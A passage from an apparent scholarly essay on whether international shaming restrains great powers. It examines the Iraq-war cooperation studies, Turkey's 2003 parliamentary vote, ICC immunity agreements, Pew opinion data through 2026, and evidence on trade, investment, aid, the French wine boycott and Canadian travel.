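Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 percent of people would choose to read a piece of criticism and would be unmoved by it, while the other 60 percent would not choose to read it but would become 10 points more supportive of the government if they did. An ordinary experiment that gave it to everyone would find an average backlash of 6 points. Outside the experiment, there would be no backlash if only the willing readers saw the criticism, but there would be a 6-point backlash if the government put it on every front page.

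A government that controls the news can influence how its citizens react to foreign criticism by deciding how many of them see it. This may be another reason why Chinese state media publicise some American criticism so widely. Because the reaction depends partly on how many people see the criticism, a backlash in an experiment doesn't show that less public criticism would do harm. Leaders in a country with a free press have less control over what people read, but they can still draw attention to an insulting remark that most voters would have missed.

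### From an answer to a policy

Respondents usually give their opinion soon after reading a few sentences, and few experiments check whether it lasts. Gruffydd-Jones admits that his Chinese respondents may only have been briefly annoyed, though many of the people he interviewed did try to explain why women's rights were better than the critic claimed. Real campaigns can go on for years, and repeated criticism might persuade people or make them tired of hearing about it.

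A change in public opinion must also influence policymakers if it is to restrain a state. Tingley and Tomz cite research suggesting that public opinion on climate change puts only modest pressure on elected officials in the United States, although other scholars point out that voters increasingly care about the issue. An American who dislikes one of a president's policies may still vote for that president because of taxes or abortion.

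Public opinion can matter in China even without competitive elections. Nie Shubin was executed for murder, and ten years later another man confessed to the killing. Gruffydd-Jones recounts how the resulting public outcry, press coverage and pressure from lawyers contributed to criminal justice reforms. Death penalty convictions fell by 75 percent between 2002 and 2013, and the political scientist Katrin Kinzelbach considers public anger over wrongful executions the main cause. But that anger was about how Chinese courts had treated Chinese people, and it did not depend on foreign criticism.

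## What governments did when opinion of the United States fell

Foreign publics can restrain a great power only through their own governments, which decide whether to support it with troops, bases and votes. The Iraq war is a useful test because opinion of the United States fell in many countries just as Washington was asking their governments for help.

### The fall and the recovery

Since 2002 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, has asked people in other countries whether they have a favourable opinion of the United States. *Trump Gets Negative Reviews Internationally* (Wike, Silver and colleagues, 2026) lists the results by year. The table shows the percentage with a favourable opinion in six countries.

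| Country | 2002 | 2008 | 2009 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 72 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 50 |
| Mexico | 64 | 47 | 68 | 61 | 40 |
| Argentina | 34 | 22 | 39 | 53 | 44 |
| Poland | 79 | 68 | 67 | 86 | 49 |
| South Korea | 53 | 70 | 78 | 77 | 45 |
| Turkey | 30 | 12 | 15 | 18 | 13 |

Pew now surveys Poland by a different method, so the last Polish figure is not strictly comparable with the others.

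In Turkey, most of the fall came before or during the invasion of Iraq, and favourable opinion had already dropped to 12 percent in March 2003. In France and Germany, more than 60 percent of people had a favourable opinion of the United States in 2002. By 2004 that share had fallen by about half in France and a third in Germany, according to figures from two pollsters compiled in *The Political Consequences of Anti-Americanism* (Keohane and Katzenstein 2005). But South Koreans came to like the United States more in these years, so anger over Iraq was not the only influence on opinion.

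In Pew's 2009 survey, taken a few months after Barack Obama became president, favourable opinion of the United States rose by 21 points in Mexico, 17 in Argentina and 10 in Japan, although American troops were still in Iraq. It hardly moved in Turkey or Poland. The recoveries fit Brewster's point that a new president can fairly easily repair damage that foreigners blame on the last one.

### Cooperation that continued

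Keohane and Katzenstein, writing in December 2005, looked for cases in which other governments had refused American requests because their people disliked the United States, and found few.

Their main example of cooperation is Afghanistan. In late 2002, at the request of the United States, NATO began planning to take over peacekeeping there. Germany, Canada and Turkey agreed, although all three opposed the coming war in Iraq. Preparations continued through February 2003, while huge crowds marched against that war. NATO took formal command in August, and all 26 of its members eventually contributed. By June 2004 Germany had 2,300 soldiers in Afghanistan. Some governments may have sent troops there partly to make up for refusing to send them to Iraq. If so, the quarrel over Iraq increased their cooperation in Afghanistan.

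They also helped pay to rebuild Iraq after the invasion. In October 2003 donors meeting in Madrid pledged $13.5 billion. Spain, Belgium, Greece and Turkey contributed to the reconstruction fund despite hostile publics, though France did not. A year later Iraq's creditors, including France, Germany and Russia, agreed to cancel about 80 percent of its debt to them. Europe and the United States avoided a serious trade war in Bush's first term, and European governments accepted Paul Wolfowitz, an architect of the invasion, as president of the World Bank.

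Keohane and Katzenstein explain this by arguing that leaders decide how much public opinion affects policy. A government that punished Washington over Iraq would have to give up something it wanted, and the ministries and businesses that stood to lose would object. Leaders are freest to ignore voters when the public can't see the details, as in intelligence work.

Keohane and Katzenstein tested the idea on Iraq itself by comparing Pew's 2002 results with a US Senate list of 49 countries in the "Coalition of the Willing". Eleven of the 31 democracies Pew had surveyed were on the list. The median share with a favourable opinion of the United States was 72 percent in those eleven and 63 percent in the other twenty. The gap was small, and there were many exceptions. Ghana, Guatemala and Kenya stayed out although at least 80 percent of their people liked the United States, while Turkey was on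 the list although only 30 percent did. Among nine non-democracies the gap was much wider, with medians of 74 percent for those on the list and 30 percent for the rest, but Keohane and Katzenstein doubt that public opinion decided policy in countries where people have no regular way of influencing it.

The list is a poor measure of cooperation because it includes Turkey, whose parliament had refused to let American troops attack from its territory, and Japan, which sent no soldiers in 2003. Washington had reason to make such lists long. Keohane and Katzenstein noticed the same problem in a scheme for intercepting weapons shipments. By official accounts it had 60 or more participating states, but one expert counted only 21 that took an active part.

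Keohane and Katzenstein also set a stricter test than shaming needs to pass. They asked whether dislike of America as a country had effects apart from those of opposition to its government's actions. When they could not separate the two, they did not attribute the effects to anti-Americanism. Critics of the invasion could succeed without anyone disliking America, as long as people objected to the invasion strongly enough that governments refused to help.

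Counting refused requests also understates the harm to the United States, because officials may stop asking for what they expect to be denied. Richard Steinberg, a law professor, told Keohane and Katzenstein that some people in Washington saw this happen from the 1990s, especially after most allies rejected American pleas over the treaty banning land mines.

### Requests for immunity from the International Criminal Court

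From 2002 the Bush administration asked governments around the world to sign agreements promising not to hand Americans over to the International Criminal Court without US consent. Judith Kelley saw this as close to a natural experiment, because the United States had asked nearly every state for the same thing within a short time, and governments had not foreseen the request when they decided whether to join the Court. Keohane and Katzenstein report how many signed.

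| | Strong rule of law | Weak rule of law |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the Court | 0 of 27 | 21 of 44 |
| Non-members | 6 of 10 | 20 of 23 |

None of the 27 members of the Court with a strong rule of law signed, but most non-members with equally strong legal systems did. This suggests that respect for law made governments unwilling to oblige Washington only if they had already committed to the Court.

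Kelley also checked whether public opinion of the United States affected which countries signed, using the 36 countries for which she had data on both. Seven members of the Court in this group had signed, and on average 73 percent of their people liked the United States, compared with 62 percent in the members that had not. But the seven were also less democratic, which makes it less likely that their people's views decided the matter. Kelley found no convincing link between opinion and signing once she took other factors into account, though with so few countries she could easily have missed a modest one.

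Washington threatened to cut military aid to countries that refused to sign. Their refusals were hard for the United States to work around, because an agreement with Uganda does not protect an American arrested in Costa Rica. Even so, the United States had concluded 95 agreements by 2011. The states that refused were mainly protecting a commitment of their own, and might have done the same even if their people had held a high opinion of the United States.

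### Goldsmith and Horiuchi's 58 countries

Goldsmith and Horiuchi (2012), in *In Search of Soft Power*, reached a different conclusion about Iraq using a different measure of opinion. In surveys between June 2002 and May 2003, Gallup International asked people whether American foreign policy had a positive effect, a negative effect or no effect on their country. For each of 58 countries, Goldsmith and Horiuchi subtracted the share who answered "negative" from the share who answered "positive". The result was −0.56 in France, −0.52 in Turkey, −0.14 in Britain and 0.79 in Albania.

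Goldsmith and Horiuchi describe soft power as a process with six steps. One government sends a message, and people in another country receive it, discuss it and perhaps change their views. If the issue matters enough to them, their leaders then face a different political risk and may change policy. The change in political risk is the important step for the theory. They expect leaders to follow public opinion about the United States only on issues the public cares about and hears about.

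They tested this on three decisions in 2003: whether a country sent troops to Iraq, whether it had an agreement in force protecting Americans from the Court, and how often it voted with the United States on UN resolutions that the State Department considered important. They measured salience by counting articles in newspapers outside the United States. The Iraq war appeared in about ten times as many articles a month as the Court, and usually in more than twenty times as many as the UN General Assembly.

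Among the 29 countries with the worse opinion of American policy, 21 percent sent troops to Iraq by the end of 2003. Among the other 29, 55 percent did. Goldsmith and Horiuchi then used a probit regression, a standard method for outcomes that either happen or don't. Before they added other factors, their estimate was

chance of sending troops = Φ(−0.06 + 1.90 × opinion)

where Φ is the function that turns a number into a probability, using the normal curve. By this formula, a country one standard deviation below the average opinion (−0.41) would have about a 20 percent chance of sending troops, and a country one standard deviation above it (0.12) about a 57 percent chance.

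Countries that like American policy may differ in other ways, so Goldsmith and Horiuchi added eleven control variables, including NATO membership, trade with the United States, American aid, wealth, democracy and whether the country had troops in Afghanistan. The table shows the resulting estimates for an otherwise average country.

| Outcome in 2003 | Opinion one standard deviation below average | Opinion one standard deviation above average |
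|---|---|---|
| Chance of sending troops to Iraq | 0.2% | 64.1% |
| Chance of an immunity agreement in force | 0.8% | 5.6% |
| Share of important UN votes cast with the United States | 47.5% | 55.8% |

The effect on troops is very large, and the other effects are small. The difference in UN votes is about one resolution out of the fourteen counted.

I trust the direction of the troop result more than its size. Only 22 of the 58 countries sent troops, and the full model uses twelve variables to explain which ones did. With so many variables and so few countries, a model can sort the countries almost perfectly and produce extreme probabilities that would not appear in another sample. The simpler estimate, from 20 to 57 percent, is easier to believe, but it leaves out everything else that might explain the pattern.

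Leaders who had already decided to join might also have persuaded their publics to agree, which would make opinion a result of policy. Goldsmith and Horiuchi therefore repeated the analysis using only surveys from before February 2003. The effect on troops shrank but remained clear, while the effect on immunity agreements was no longer statistically significant. They also used Pew's 2002 questions about the United States and its people to predict opinion of American policy, and got a similar result for troops, but only 25 countries had the data.

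The evidence that salience matters is weaker than the evidence that opinion matters. Sending soldiers to a war gets more press coverage than casting a UN vote, but it also puts the soldiers' lives at risk. Three decisions are too few to tell whether leaders were responding to the publicity or to the danger.

Some countries' decisions on Iraq matched public opinion of American policy more closely than others. Britain, Australia and Canada all had troops in Afghanistan and considered sending troops to Iraq. In January 2003, negative views of American policy outnumbered positive ones by 12 points in Britain, 20 in Australia and 31 in Canada. Of the three, only Canada stayed out, and opposition in Quebec strongly influenced its prime minister, Jean Chrétien. But the Netherlands and Spain sent troops even though their people thought worse of American policy than Canadians did.

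The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because they measured different things. Goldsmith and Horiuchi counted soldiers, while the other study counted names on a list, and they used opinion of American foreign policy rather than opinion of America. Both studies also found that opinion mattered little on issues that drew less public attention. If that is right, shaming a great power may reduce the troops it gets for an unpopular war but have little effect on cooperation in intelligence, trade talks or port security, where few voters know what their government is doing.

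In the summer of 2002, German Chancellor Gerhard Schröder was heading for defeat in that year's election. He campaigned against an invasion of Iraq, which more than 70 percent of Germans opposed, and ruled out taking part even if the UN approved. His party closed the gap and he remained chancellor. His government sent no troops, but it let American forces use their German bases and airspace during the war.

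### Turkey's two votes

Before the war, public hostility hurt the United States most in Turkey. American commanders wanted to invade Iraq from the north as well as the south, and the northern force would have to cross Turkish territory. According to Goldsmith and Horiuchi, Turkey's leaders expected $26 billion in financial support in return for an airbase and other facilities. The United States also accepted that up to 40,000 Turkish troops might enter northern Iraq, where Turkey feared the Kurds would form their own state. Turkey's cabinet agreed to the plan.

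Polls found that 90 to 95 percent of Turks opposed involvement in the war. Members of parliament received hundreds of text messages a day telling them to vote no. The constitution required parliament's consent, and on 1 March 2003 parliament refused to approve the plan. The invasion began later that month without the northern front.

Goldsmith and Horiuchi compare Turkey with Bulgaria, whose leaders hoped to join NATO and so also wanted to help. About one in seven Turks, and a similar share of Bulgarians, thought American policy was good for their country. But 66 percent of Turks thought it was bad, compared with 28 percent of Bulgarians. Most Bulgarians had no firm view. Bulgaria's parliament backed participation by 165 votes to none, with 48 abstentions.

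Public anger was one of several reasons for the Turkish vote. Keohane and Katzenstein also mention splits in the governing party, the army's failure to support the plan openly, sympathy for fellow Muslims and fear of a Kurdish state. They think dislike of America may have played a part, but cannot separate it from opposition to the war. The vote still shows that a government can fail to get its parliament to agree to help a great power, even when it wants to help and stands to gain billions.

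In October a new government under Recep Tayyip Erdoğan persuaded parliament to authorise sending Turkish troops to Iraq. Most Turks still opposed taking part, though less fiercely. The vote was about helping to occupy the country, and it did not reverse the earlier decision, since American forces no longer needed a northern front. The Iraqis turned the offer down, so Turkish troops never took part. By March 2004 about 30 percent of Turks again had a favourable opinion of the United States, as in 2002, although the figure later fell to new lows.

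### Payments and threats

Governments may have joined the coalition because Washington paid or threatened them. *Coalition of the bribed and bullied?* (2008) concludes that American offers of foreign aid, military aid and market access often worked, as did threats of economic sanctions.

This could undermine Goldsmith and Horiuchi's result. In their data, people in Western Europe tended to think badly of American policy, and people in several poorer countries thought better of it. If poorer governments were also easier to win over with money, opinion might appear to explain support that the United States had bought. Goldsmith and Horiuchi adjusted for wealth and for American aid in 2002, and the effect of opinion remained. Countries that received more military aid were also more likely to send troops. But the 2002 aid figures leave out what Washington promised a year later to win support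 for the war, such as the money it offered Turkey.

A loss of reputation can also raise what a state has to pay other governments for their help. Suppose, using made-up figures, that a government would gain 4 from helping Washington but lose 5 at home if its public were mildly opposed, or 9 if its public were furious. Washington would have to pay it a little over 1 in the first case and a little over 5 in the second. If Washington paid in both cases, the government would join in both. A researcher who compared public opinion with whether governments joined would then find no connection, even though the greater anger had raised the American payment by 4.

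Such payments could explain Keohane and Katzenstein's weak result on the coalition. They would also support Finnemore's argument that a dominant state without legitimacy has to pay for what it once got by asking. Nobody has shown that this happened on a large scale, because that would require knowing what each partner got and what it would have accepted when opinion of the United States was higher. Turkey at least shows that money had limits, since an offer of billions failed once the public was angry enough.

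### Soft balancing

In 2005 scholars disagreed about whether this resistance was the start of a broader effort to check American power. States have often responded to a powerful rival by arming or forming alliances against it, which political scientists call balancing. Robert Pape, of the University of Chicago, argued in *Soft Balancing against the United States* (2005) that other major powers had begun to do something similar by non-military means. They could refuse access to their territory, as Turkey had, or use the UN to delay a war, as France, Germany and Russia had. Such moves could not stop the American army, but they could make it harder to use.

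Pape's argument was partly about reputation. He thought other powers had put up with American strength because they did not expect the United States to use it aggressively, and that the invasion of Iraq had damaged that belief. He warned that if the United States continued to act alone, governments that had learned to trust one another while resisting it diplomatically might later resist it militarily.

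Brooks and Wohlforth replied in *Hard Times for Soft Balancing* (2005) that Pape had given a new name to ordinary diplomacy. Governments may oppose the United States because they think a policy is wrong, want to win an election, have money at stake or worry about their own region. Schröder's campaign can be explained without a theory of balancing. They argued that evidence of balancing would have to show that a government acted to restrain American power in general.

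Keir Lieber and Gerard Alexander made a similar case in *Waiting for Balancing* (2005). They pointed out that other major powers were not building up their armies in response to the United States. Most governments had little reason to, because American policy after the September 2001 attacks threatened only a few hostile states and terrorist groups. Lieber and Alexander thought soft balancing looked no different from the diplomatic friction that had always existed between Washington and its allies.

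It is hard to tell whether distrust of the United States drove European defence plans. In September 2003 Britain, France and Germany agreed that the European Union should have its own military planning body outside NATO. Keohane and Katzenstein think that distrust of American methods pushed such projects forward. But the projects began earlier, after Britain and France agreed in 1998 that the EU needed its own forces, largely because Europe had struggled with the wars in the Balkans. Britain had also invaded Iraq alongside the United States, which made it an unlikely partner in a plan to restrain American power.

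On the evidence from 2003 to 2005, I think Pape's critics explain the governments' motives better than he does. Governments that wanted to weaken the United States would hardly have sent soldiers to Afghanistan and written off Iraq's debts. The governments in question opposed one American policy while continuing to help with others. Their motives help predict whether resistance will grow, but matter less to how much it hampers a particular war, since losing the use of a Turkish port causes the same military problem whatever Turkey's reasons.

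### A second fall, in 2025 and 2026

Opinion of the United States has fallen again during President Trump's second term. Pew interviewed 42,151 people in 36 countries and territories between February and May 2026. In the median country, 37 percent had a favourable opinion of the United States and 57 percent an unfavourable one. Favourable opinion was 27 percent in both France and Germany, less than half its 2002 level. In South Korea, where opinion had improved during the Iraq war, it fell from 77 percent in 2024 to 45 percent.

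People in 25 of 36 places now view China more favourably than the United States, while the United States leads in six (WRVO, 2026). More people also have confidence in Xi Jinping than in Trump, according to Pew Research Center's *People in Many Countries Now View China More Positively Than the U.S* (2026).

Pew also asked whether the United States is a reliable partner, which is closer to what treaty scholars mean by reputation. Between 2022 and 2026, the share of people who said it was fell from 83 to 35 percent in Canada, from 83 to 39 percent in Germany, and from 83 to 31 percent in Sweden. In Hungary, where Trump is more popular than in most of Europe, it rose from 59 to 65 percent.

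As in 2009, much of this may depend on who is president. Pew Research Center's *In Trump’s second term, international views of U.S. are increasingly linked* shows that opinion of the United States in 23 countries now follows confidence in its president more closely than before. That suggests a successor could repair some of the damage. But Americans have elected Trump twice, and foreigners who blame the voters may take longer to trust the country again.

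It is hard to tell how much shaming contributed to the new fall in opinion, because people also had direct reasons to disapprove of the United States. Trump has imposed tariffs on allies and threatened to take territory from them by force. A Dane who fears for Greenland, or a Canadian whose employer has lost American customers, can object without hearing any critic. Across ten European countries, Pew found the most disapproval of Trump's handling of tariffs and Greenland, at a median of 85 percent each, compared with 78 percent for Iran. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February, and Pew's analysis suggests that opinion of the United States worsened in some countries as the war went on.

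Slaughter (2026) raises the same difficulty in *Does the Decline of US Soft Power Matter?* She describes a poll from late 2025 in which, on average, only 16 percent of people in ten European countries saw the United States as an ally, while 20 percent saw it as a rival or an enemy. Opinion held up better in Brazil, India, South Africa and Turkey, where Slaughter suggests people may never have believed that the United States lived up to its values. If so, they had less to be disappointed about, much as a violation that everyone expected does not harm reputation in Guzman's model.

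It is harder to establish how governments have acted than what their citizens think, because governments condemn in public but often withdraw cooperation quietly. When the United States skipped its human rights review, the European Union expressed regret but withdrew no cooperation. At Davos in January 2026, the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, called on middle-sized powers to build a new order based on rules. The speech was not itself a withdrawal of cooperation, but it could lead to one later.

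Intelligence sharing provides a clearer example. In November 2025 CNN reported that Britain had stopped sharing some information about boats suspected of carrying drugs in the Caribbean, because the United States was sinking such boats and British officials thought the attacks were illegal. Marco Rubio, the American secretary of state, denied the report. If the report is right, a close ally withheld useful intelligence over a violation of a legal norm, though the attacks continued. Goldsmith and Horiuchi's theory would not have predicted Britain's decision, because the theory relies on public pressure and most British voters knew little about the matter.

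The war with Iran is harder to interpret. Britain, Australia and Poland sent troops into Iraq with the Americans in March 2003. The United States began the 2026 war with one partner, Israel, where 81 percent of people view the United States favourably. The smaller coalition might mean that other governments refused to join, or that the United States did not want them or did not ask. Keohane and Katzenstein raised this problem about requests that are never made. Ordinary diplomacy with rivals also continued, and Xi received Trump in Beijing that May.

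Slaughter also thinks the Trump administration does not want the things it is losing. She expects it to become harder for the United States to build coalitions against Russia and China, win votes in international bodies and promote democracy with its allies, all of which earlier presidents wanted.

I think she is right about votes and democracy programmes, but Trump wants other things from foreign governments. As Slaughter summarises it, his National Security Strategy aims to reduce the flow of migrants and drugs through Latin America, keep rival powers out of the region, secure American supply chains and get American standards adopted for new technologies. Other governments can help or hinder each of these aims. The strategy also lists soft power among its means.

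### A higher price for the same war

Foreign opposition made the Iraq war more expensive for American taxpayers and left American soldiers to do more of the fighting. The United States lost its northern front, got no troops from Canada, France or Germany, and gave money and favours to the partners it did find. Some of those partners began withdrawing their soldiers in February 2004.

None of this prevented the war, partly because no single refusal was enough. American forces could not cross Turkey, so they invaded from Kuwait. Without Canadian and German soldiers, they relied more on their own. The more alternatives a state has, the more partners must refuse at the same time before it has to give up a plan.

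This is also why the immunity agreements and the invasion turned out differently. Each member of the Court could deny the United States something no other country could provide, so a small state's refusal mattered as much within its own borders as a large state's did within its own. In a war, a small state's refusal matters only if that state controls something scarce, such as a route or a base. Turkey did, and its parliament changed the invasion plan but could not stop the invasion.

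The timing of these consequences made them an even weaker deterrent. The Bush administration knew about the Turkish vote before the invasion began, but could not yet know how many partners would leave or how far opinion would fall. Pew's lowest figure for favorable opinion of the United States in Turkey during the Bush years, 9 percent, dates from 2007.

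## Effects on trade, investment and travel

Buyers, investors and tourists can punish a state without waiting for their governments to act. A shopper who avoids American products, for example, has little reason to fear retaliation from Washington. Most research on the resulting economic losses concerns ordinary states, many of them poor, but there is some evidence about the United States too.

### Exports

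Peterson, Murdie and Asal (2016), in *Human Rights, NGO Shaming and the Exports of Abusive States*, studied trade between pairs of countries from 1990 to 2008. They used a gravity model, the standard statistical model of trade, which relates trade between two countries to factors such as the size of their economies. They concluded that abuse alone does little damage to a state's exports, and that the damage grows as human rights organisations draw more attention to the abuse, but only among importers that respect human rights better. Similarly abusive importers don't react, even when the abuse is well publicised.

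The estimates in their appendix give an idea of the size. For sales to the more respectful importers, one version of the model implies

change in the logarithm of exports = (0.070 − 0.021 × abuse) × ln(1 + shaming events)

where abuse is a score from 0 to 8 for violations of physical integrity rights. Take an exporter with the worst score, 8. If human rights organisations criticise it three times in a year instead of not at all, its exports to these buyers are about 13 percent lower. For an exporter with a score of 4, the difference is only about 2 percent. The matching estimates for sales to abusive importers are too close to zero to tell apart from no effect.

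Peterson and colleagues got similar results when they left out importers that were democracies or among the richest countries, so the penalty does not come only from wealthy Western shoppers. When they compared each country's total exports over time, they found no clear effect of either abuse or shaming, though a different version of that model did show some loss. They suggest that shaming may mostly change whom a country sells to and do less to reduce how much it sells.

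That would limit what shaming can do to a great power, which usually has many trading partners. China can sell to dozens of governments that treat their own people badly. The United States is more exposed because many of its largest customers are democracies, but those customers would have to replace what they now buy from it.

### Foreign investment

Companies that invest abroad also have reputations to protect. In 1992 the UN Commission on Human Rights criticised Myanmar's military government. Three months later the clothing company Levi Strauss withdrew, saying it could not do business there without directly supporting the government. Liz Claiborne, Eddie Bauer, Macy's and Texaco also withdrew over the next few years. The energy company Unocal stayed, although *The New York Times* told it to leave. In 1997 the United States banned new American investment in Myanmar.

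Barry, Clay and Flynn (2013) tested whether companies generally behave this way. Like Murdie and Davis, they measured shaming from Reuters reports. They found that developing countries received less foreign direct investment when they were shamed more. Such investment gives a foreign company a lasting stake in a business, such as a factory or a mine. They also found that foreign companies invested more where governments respected human rights, according to *Political scientist tracks human rights* (McAdam, 2013).

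*Human Rights Shaming and FDI*, by Vadlamannati, Janz and Berntsen, reached a different conclusion about rights organisations. It covered 165 countries between 1977 and 2013 and found that criticism from these groups had no clear effect on foreign investment, though this test used fewer years of data. But a country condemned in a public resolution by one of the UN's human rights bodies received about 49 percent less foreign investment the next year. Milder UN steps, such as a critical statement from the chair, had no clear effect.

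The 49 percent figure is probably too high, because Vadlamannati and colleagues seem to have read coefficients from a logarithmic model directly as percentages, which exaggerates large effects. In the same article, they estimate that a resolution against a country with the heaviest press coverage would cut investment by about 145 percent. Investment can turn negative if companies pull out, but misread coefficients are a likelier explanation. If so, the correct figure for an ordinary resolution is about 39 percent. That is still a heavy loss, although a government that draws a UN resolution may also be frightening investors in other ways.

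There are two possible explanations for why a resolution and a press release affect investment differently. First, as Lebovic and Voeten argued, a resolution shows that the targeted government lacked the support to block it, so investors may expect trouble with trade agreements and loans. Second, a resolution singles out the worst cases, so a company that stays risks more damage to its reputation.

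Neither explanation applies well to a great power that can defeat a resolution. China had the highest yearly count of human rights stories in *The New York Times* in these data, at 327, yet Vadlamannati and colleagues cite it as a state powerful enough to have avoided condemnation. They found no clear effect of press coverage on investment when there was no resolution. This suggests that bad press did little to reduce foreign investment in China in those years.

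Governments can also protect investors from embarrassment by signing human rights treaties. *Are human rights treaties a "reputational umbrella" for foreign investment?*, an openDemocracy article by the political scientist Ana Carolina Garriga, describes her study of 135 developing countries between 1982 and 2011. Abuses often deterred investors, but when a government joined human rights treaties, companies had some cover for investing even if the country was very abusive, since a chief executive can point to the treaty when a shareholder complains.

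### Aid

Donors have more direct influence over a government that depends on them. In *Human rights shaming through INGOs and foreign aid delivery*, Dietrich and Murdie (2017) studied aid from 23 rich countries between 2004 and 2010. Donors can give money to the recipient's government or bypass it by paying charities, international organisations and companies instead. On average, 56 percent of aid bypassed the government. That share rose to 60 percent if human rights organisations had shamed the recipient once in the previous year, and to 63 percent if they had shamed it three times.

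The total amount of aid did not change. If a country receives $100 million, three episodes of shaming would reduce the amount that passes through its government from about $44 million to $37 million. Ministers would lose some control over the money, but clinics and schools need not close. A Swedish official told Dietrich and Murdie that when rights groups criticize dictators in the national newspaper, "we feel direct pressure to act".

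The pattern appeared among the smaller donors. Dietrich and Murdie found no reliable response from the five they classed as major powers: the United States, Britain, Germany, France and Japan. They think such governments more often have military or commercial reasons to keep giving aid. In 2013 Egypt's government violently repressed protesters and most Americans favoured sanctions, but the United States did not change its aid much. However, the difference between small and large donors' responses was not statistically significant, and the results for large donors varied so much that they don't rule out a response of similar size.

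Donors' willingness to help an abusive state may also depend on how much they stand to gain, according to research by Justin Esarey and Jacqueline DeMeritt described in *Shaming a country for human rights abuse can have varying results* (2016). Vadlamannati and colleagues add that this research linked UN condemnation to lower aid from individual governments only for states that had been receiving little.

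Rich countries don't receive aid, so the threat of losing it cannot restrain them. The evidence on investment also doesn't help much to predict how companies would treat the United States. Barry, Clay and Flynn studied developing countries, and a company gives up far less by avoiding Myanmar than by avoiding the American market. Shaming can more easily hurt a rich country through its exports. The United States exported about $3.2 trillion of goods and services in 2024, including what foreign tourists spent there.

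### French wine in 2003

The best-studied boycott between rich countries over the Iraq war was an American one against France. In early 2003, as France threatened a veto in the UN Security Council, American television hosts and politicians urged people to stop buying French goods, especially wine. Two groups of economists used supermarket sales to test whether people did, and reached different conclusions.

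| | Chavis and Leslie | Ashenfelter and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Places covered | Boston, Houston, Los Angeles and San Diego | 64 markets across the United States |
| Period covered | December 2001 to November 2003 | Autumn 2001 to May 2003 |
| Sales recorded | Weekly | Every four weeks |
| Main finding | Sales 13 percent lower over six months | No effect |

Ashenfelter, Ciccarella and Shatz (2007), in *French Wine and the U.S. Boycott of 2003*, found that the boycott had no detectable effect on supermarket sales of French wine. French wine's share of supermarket wine revenue did fall, from 3.11 percent in the sixteen weeks before late January 2003 to 2.55 percent in the next sixteen. But sales of French wine drop every winter after the holidays, because Americans buy a lot of Champagne for Christmas and New Year, and French wine had also been losing market share for some time. Using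 sales of nearly 4,700 brands, the economists found that these two patterns explained the whole fall.

Ashenfelter and colleagues criticise Larry Chavis and Phillip Leslie for leaving the holidays out of some of their calculations, and for dating the boycott from the start of the war in March, when newspapers had begun discussing it in mid-February. This criticism does not settle the matter, because Chavis and Leslie also used a second method, which allowed for the holidays and estimated how long the boycott lasted from press and television coverage. Ashenfelter and colleagues did not test that method. Their own data also end in May, so they cannot show what happened in the summer.

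Some Americans may have bought French wine because they agreed with France, which would have offset part of any boycott. Denmark was more united in 1995, when France announced nuclear tests in the South Pacific. All the Danish political parties signed a letter of protest, and several retailers stopped selling French products. Ashenfelter and colleagues cite research by Bentzen and Smith, who found that French wine lost sales in Denmark even after accounting for seasonal changes and a long-term decline, though price changes may have contributed. France ended its tests in January 1996, but it had said at the outset that the series would be its last, so the Danish boycott deserves little credit.

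Guy Michaels and Xiaojia Zhi, in *Freedom Fries* (2010), studied all trade in goods between the United States and France. The share of Americans with a favourable view of France fell by 48 percentage points between 2002 and 2003. They estimate that worsening attitudes reduced trade between the two countries by about 9 percent. Trade in materials and parts bought by companies fell by about 8 percent, which suggests that managers, like shoppers, acted on their feelings, or expected their customers to.

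Sonal Pandya and Rajkumar Venkatesan found that supermarket brands that merely sounded French lost market share too, so this kind of boycott can easily hurt an American company with a French name. They say in the University of Virginia's *Study Tracks U.S. Boycott of French-Sounding Products During 2003 Iraq War* that most research infers boycotts from indirect evidence such as trade figures, share prices or surveys, and that what people tell surveyors often differs from what they buy.

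These studies show that anger between friendly rich countries can reduce trade. But France was the critic here, and Americans boycotted it for opposing their government's war. The lost trade hurt both countries, but it mattered more to France, whose economy was about a sixth the size of America's. A smaller country that shames a great power therefore risks retaliation from the great power's consumers as well as its government. That makes partners less likely to speak out, even if no official in Washington threatens them.

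### American brands and exports

Keohane and Katzenstein found little evidence that, after the invasion of Iraq, foreigners boycotted American products or refused to visit the United States because they disliked it, although journalists had reported formal and informal boycotts of brands associated with the country. Avoiding travel seemed an even easier way to protest than boycotting products, because someone who dislikes America can take a holiday somewhere else.

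They warned that this did not prove that dislike of America had no effects, since they had looked only for people who acted on it against their own interests. But favourable opinion had already fallen sharply in several large European markets when they wrote. If many consumers had been willing to act on their dislike, some sign of it should have appeared in company sales.

*Agent Orange* (2019), by the economist Andrew Rose, covered many more countries and found a larger effect. It is one of the few studies to concentrate on great powers. It compared exports from the United States, China, Russia, Germany and Britain with Gallup polls from 2006 to 2017, which asked people in up to 157 countries whether they approved of those five countries' leaders. A country exported more to places where more people approved of its leadership. Each additional 1 percent of approval was associated with about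 0.66 percent more exports.

Approval of American leadership fell by more than 20 percent between 2016 and 2017, when Trump succeeded Obama. Rose conservatively estimates that this reduced American exports by at least $3 billion. Multiplying the fall by his estimate of the average effect gives a much larger loss, about 13 percent of exports, or some $200 billion of goods. American exports of goods grew in 2017. They might have grown faster if approval had not fallen, but a loss of $200 billion is hard to believe.

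Approval may also partly reflect other things, such as good relations between governments. Governments that get on well may sign trade agreements, encourage business visits and speak kindly of each other on television, all of which could raise both approval and exports. Rose's figures also don't show why people disapproved, because Gallup records the same answer from someone who objects to a war as from someone who fears a tariff.

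### Canadians stay at home

The clearest recent loss was in Canadian travel to the United States. Statistics Canada counted 37 percent fewer return trips by car from the United States in July 2025 than in July 2024, and about 26 percent fewer by air. The exchange rate cannot explain the drop, because it was almost the same in both months. A general decline in foreign travel cannot explain it either, because Canadians made more trips to other foreign countries.

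Tariffs do not make a weekend in Vermont more expensive, so they must have discouraged travel mainly by making Canadians angry or worried about their jobs. President Trump had also said repeatedly that Canada should become an American state. In February 2025 Justin Trudeau, then prime minister, suggested that people change their holiday plans and stay in Canada. Border policy probably also contributed. That spring, reports spread widely that American officers had detained travellers or turned them back, and the United States began enforcing a rule that Canadians staying for 30 days or more must register. Retired Canadians who cancelled a winter in Florida might have been protesting or put off by the paperwork.

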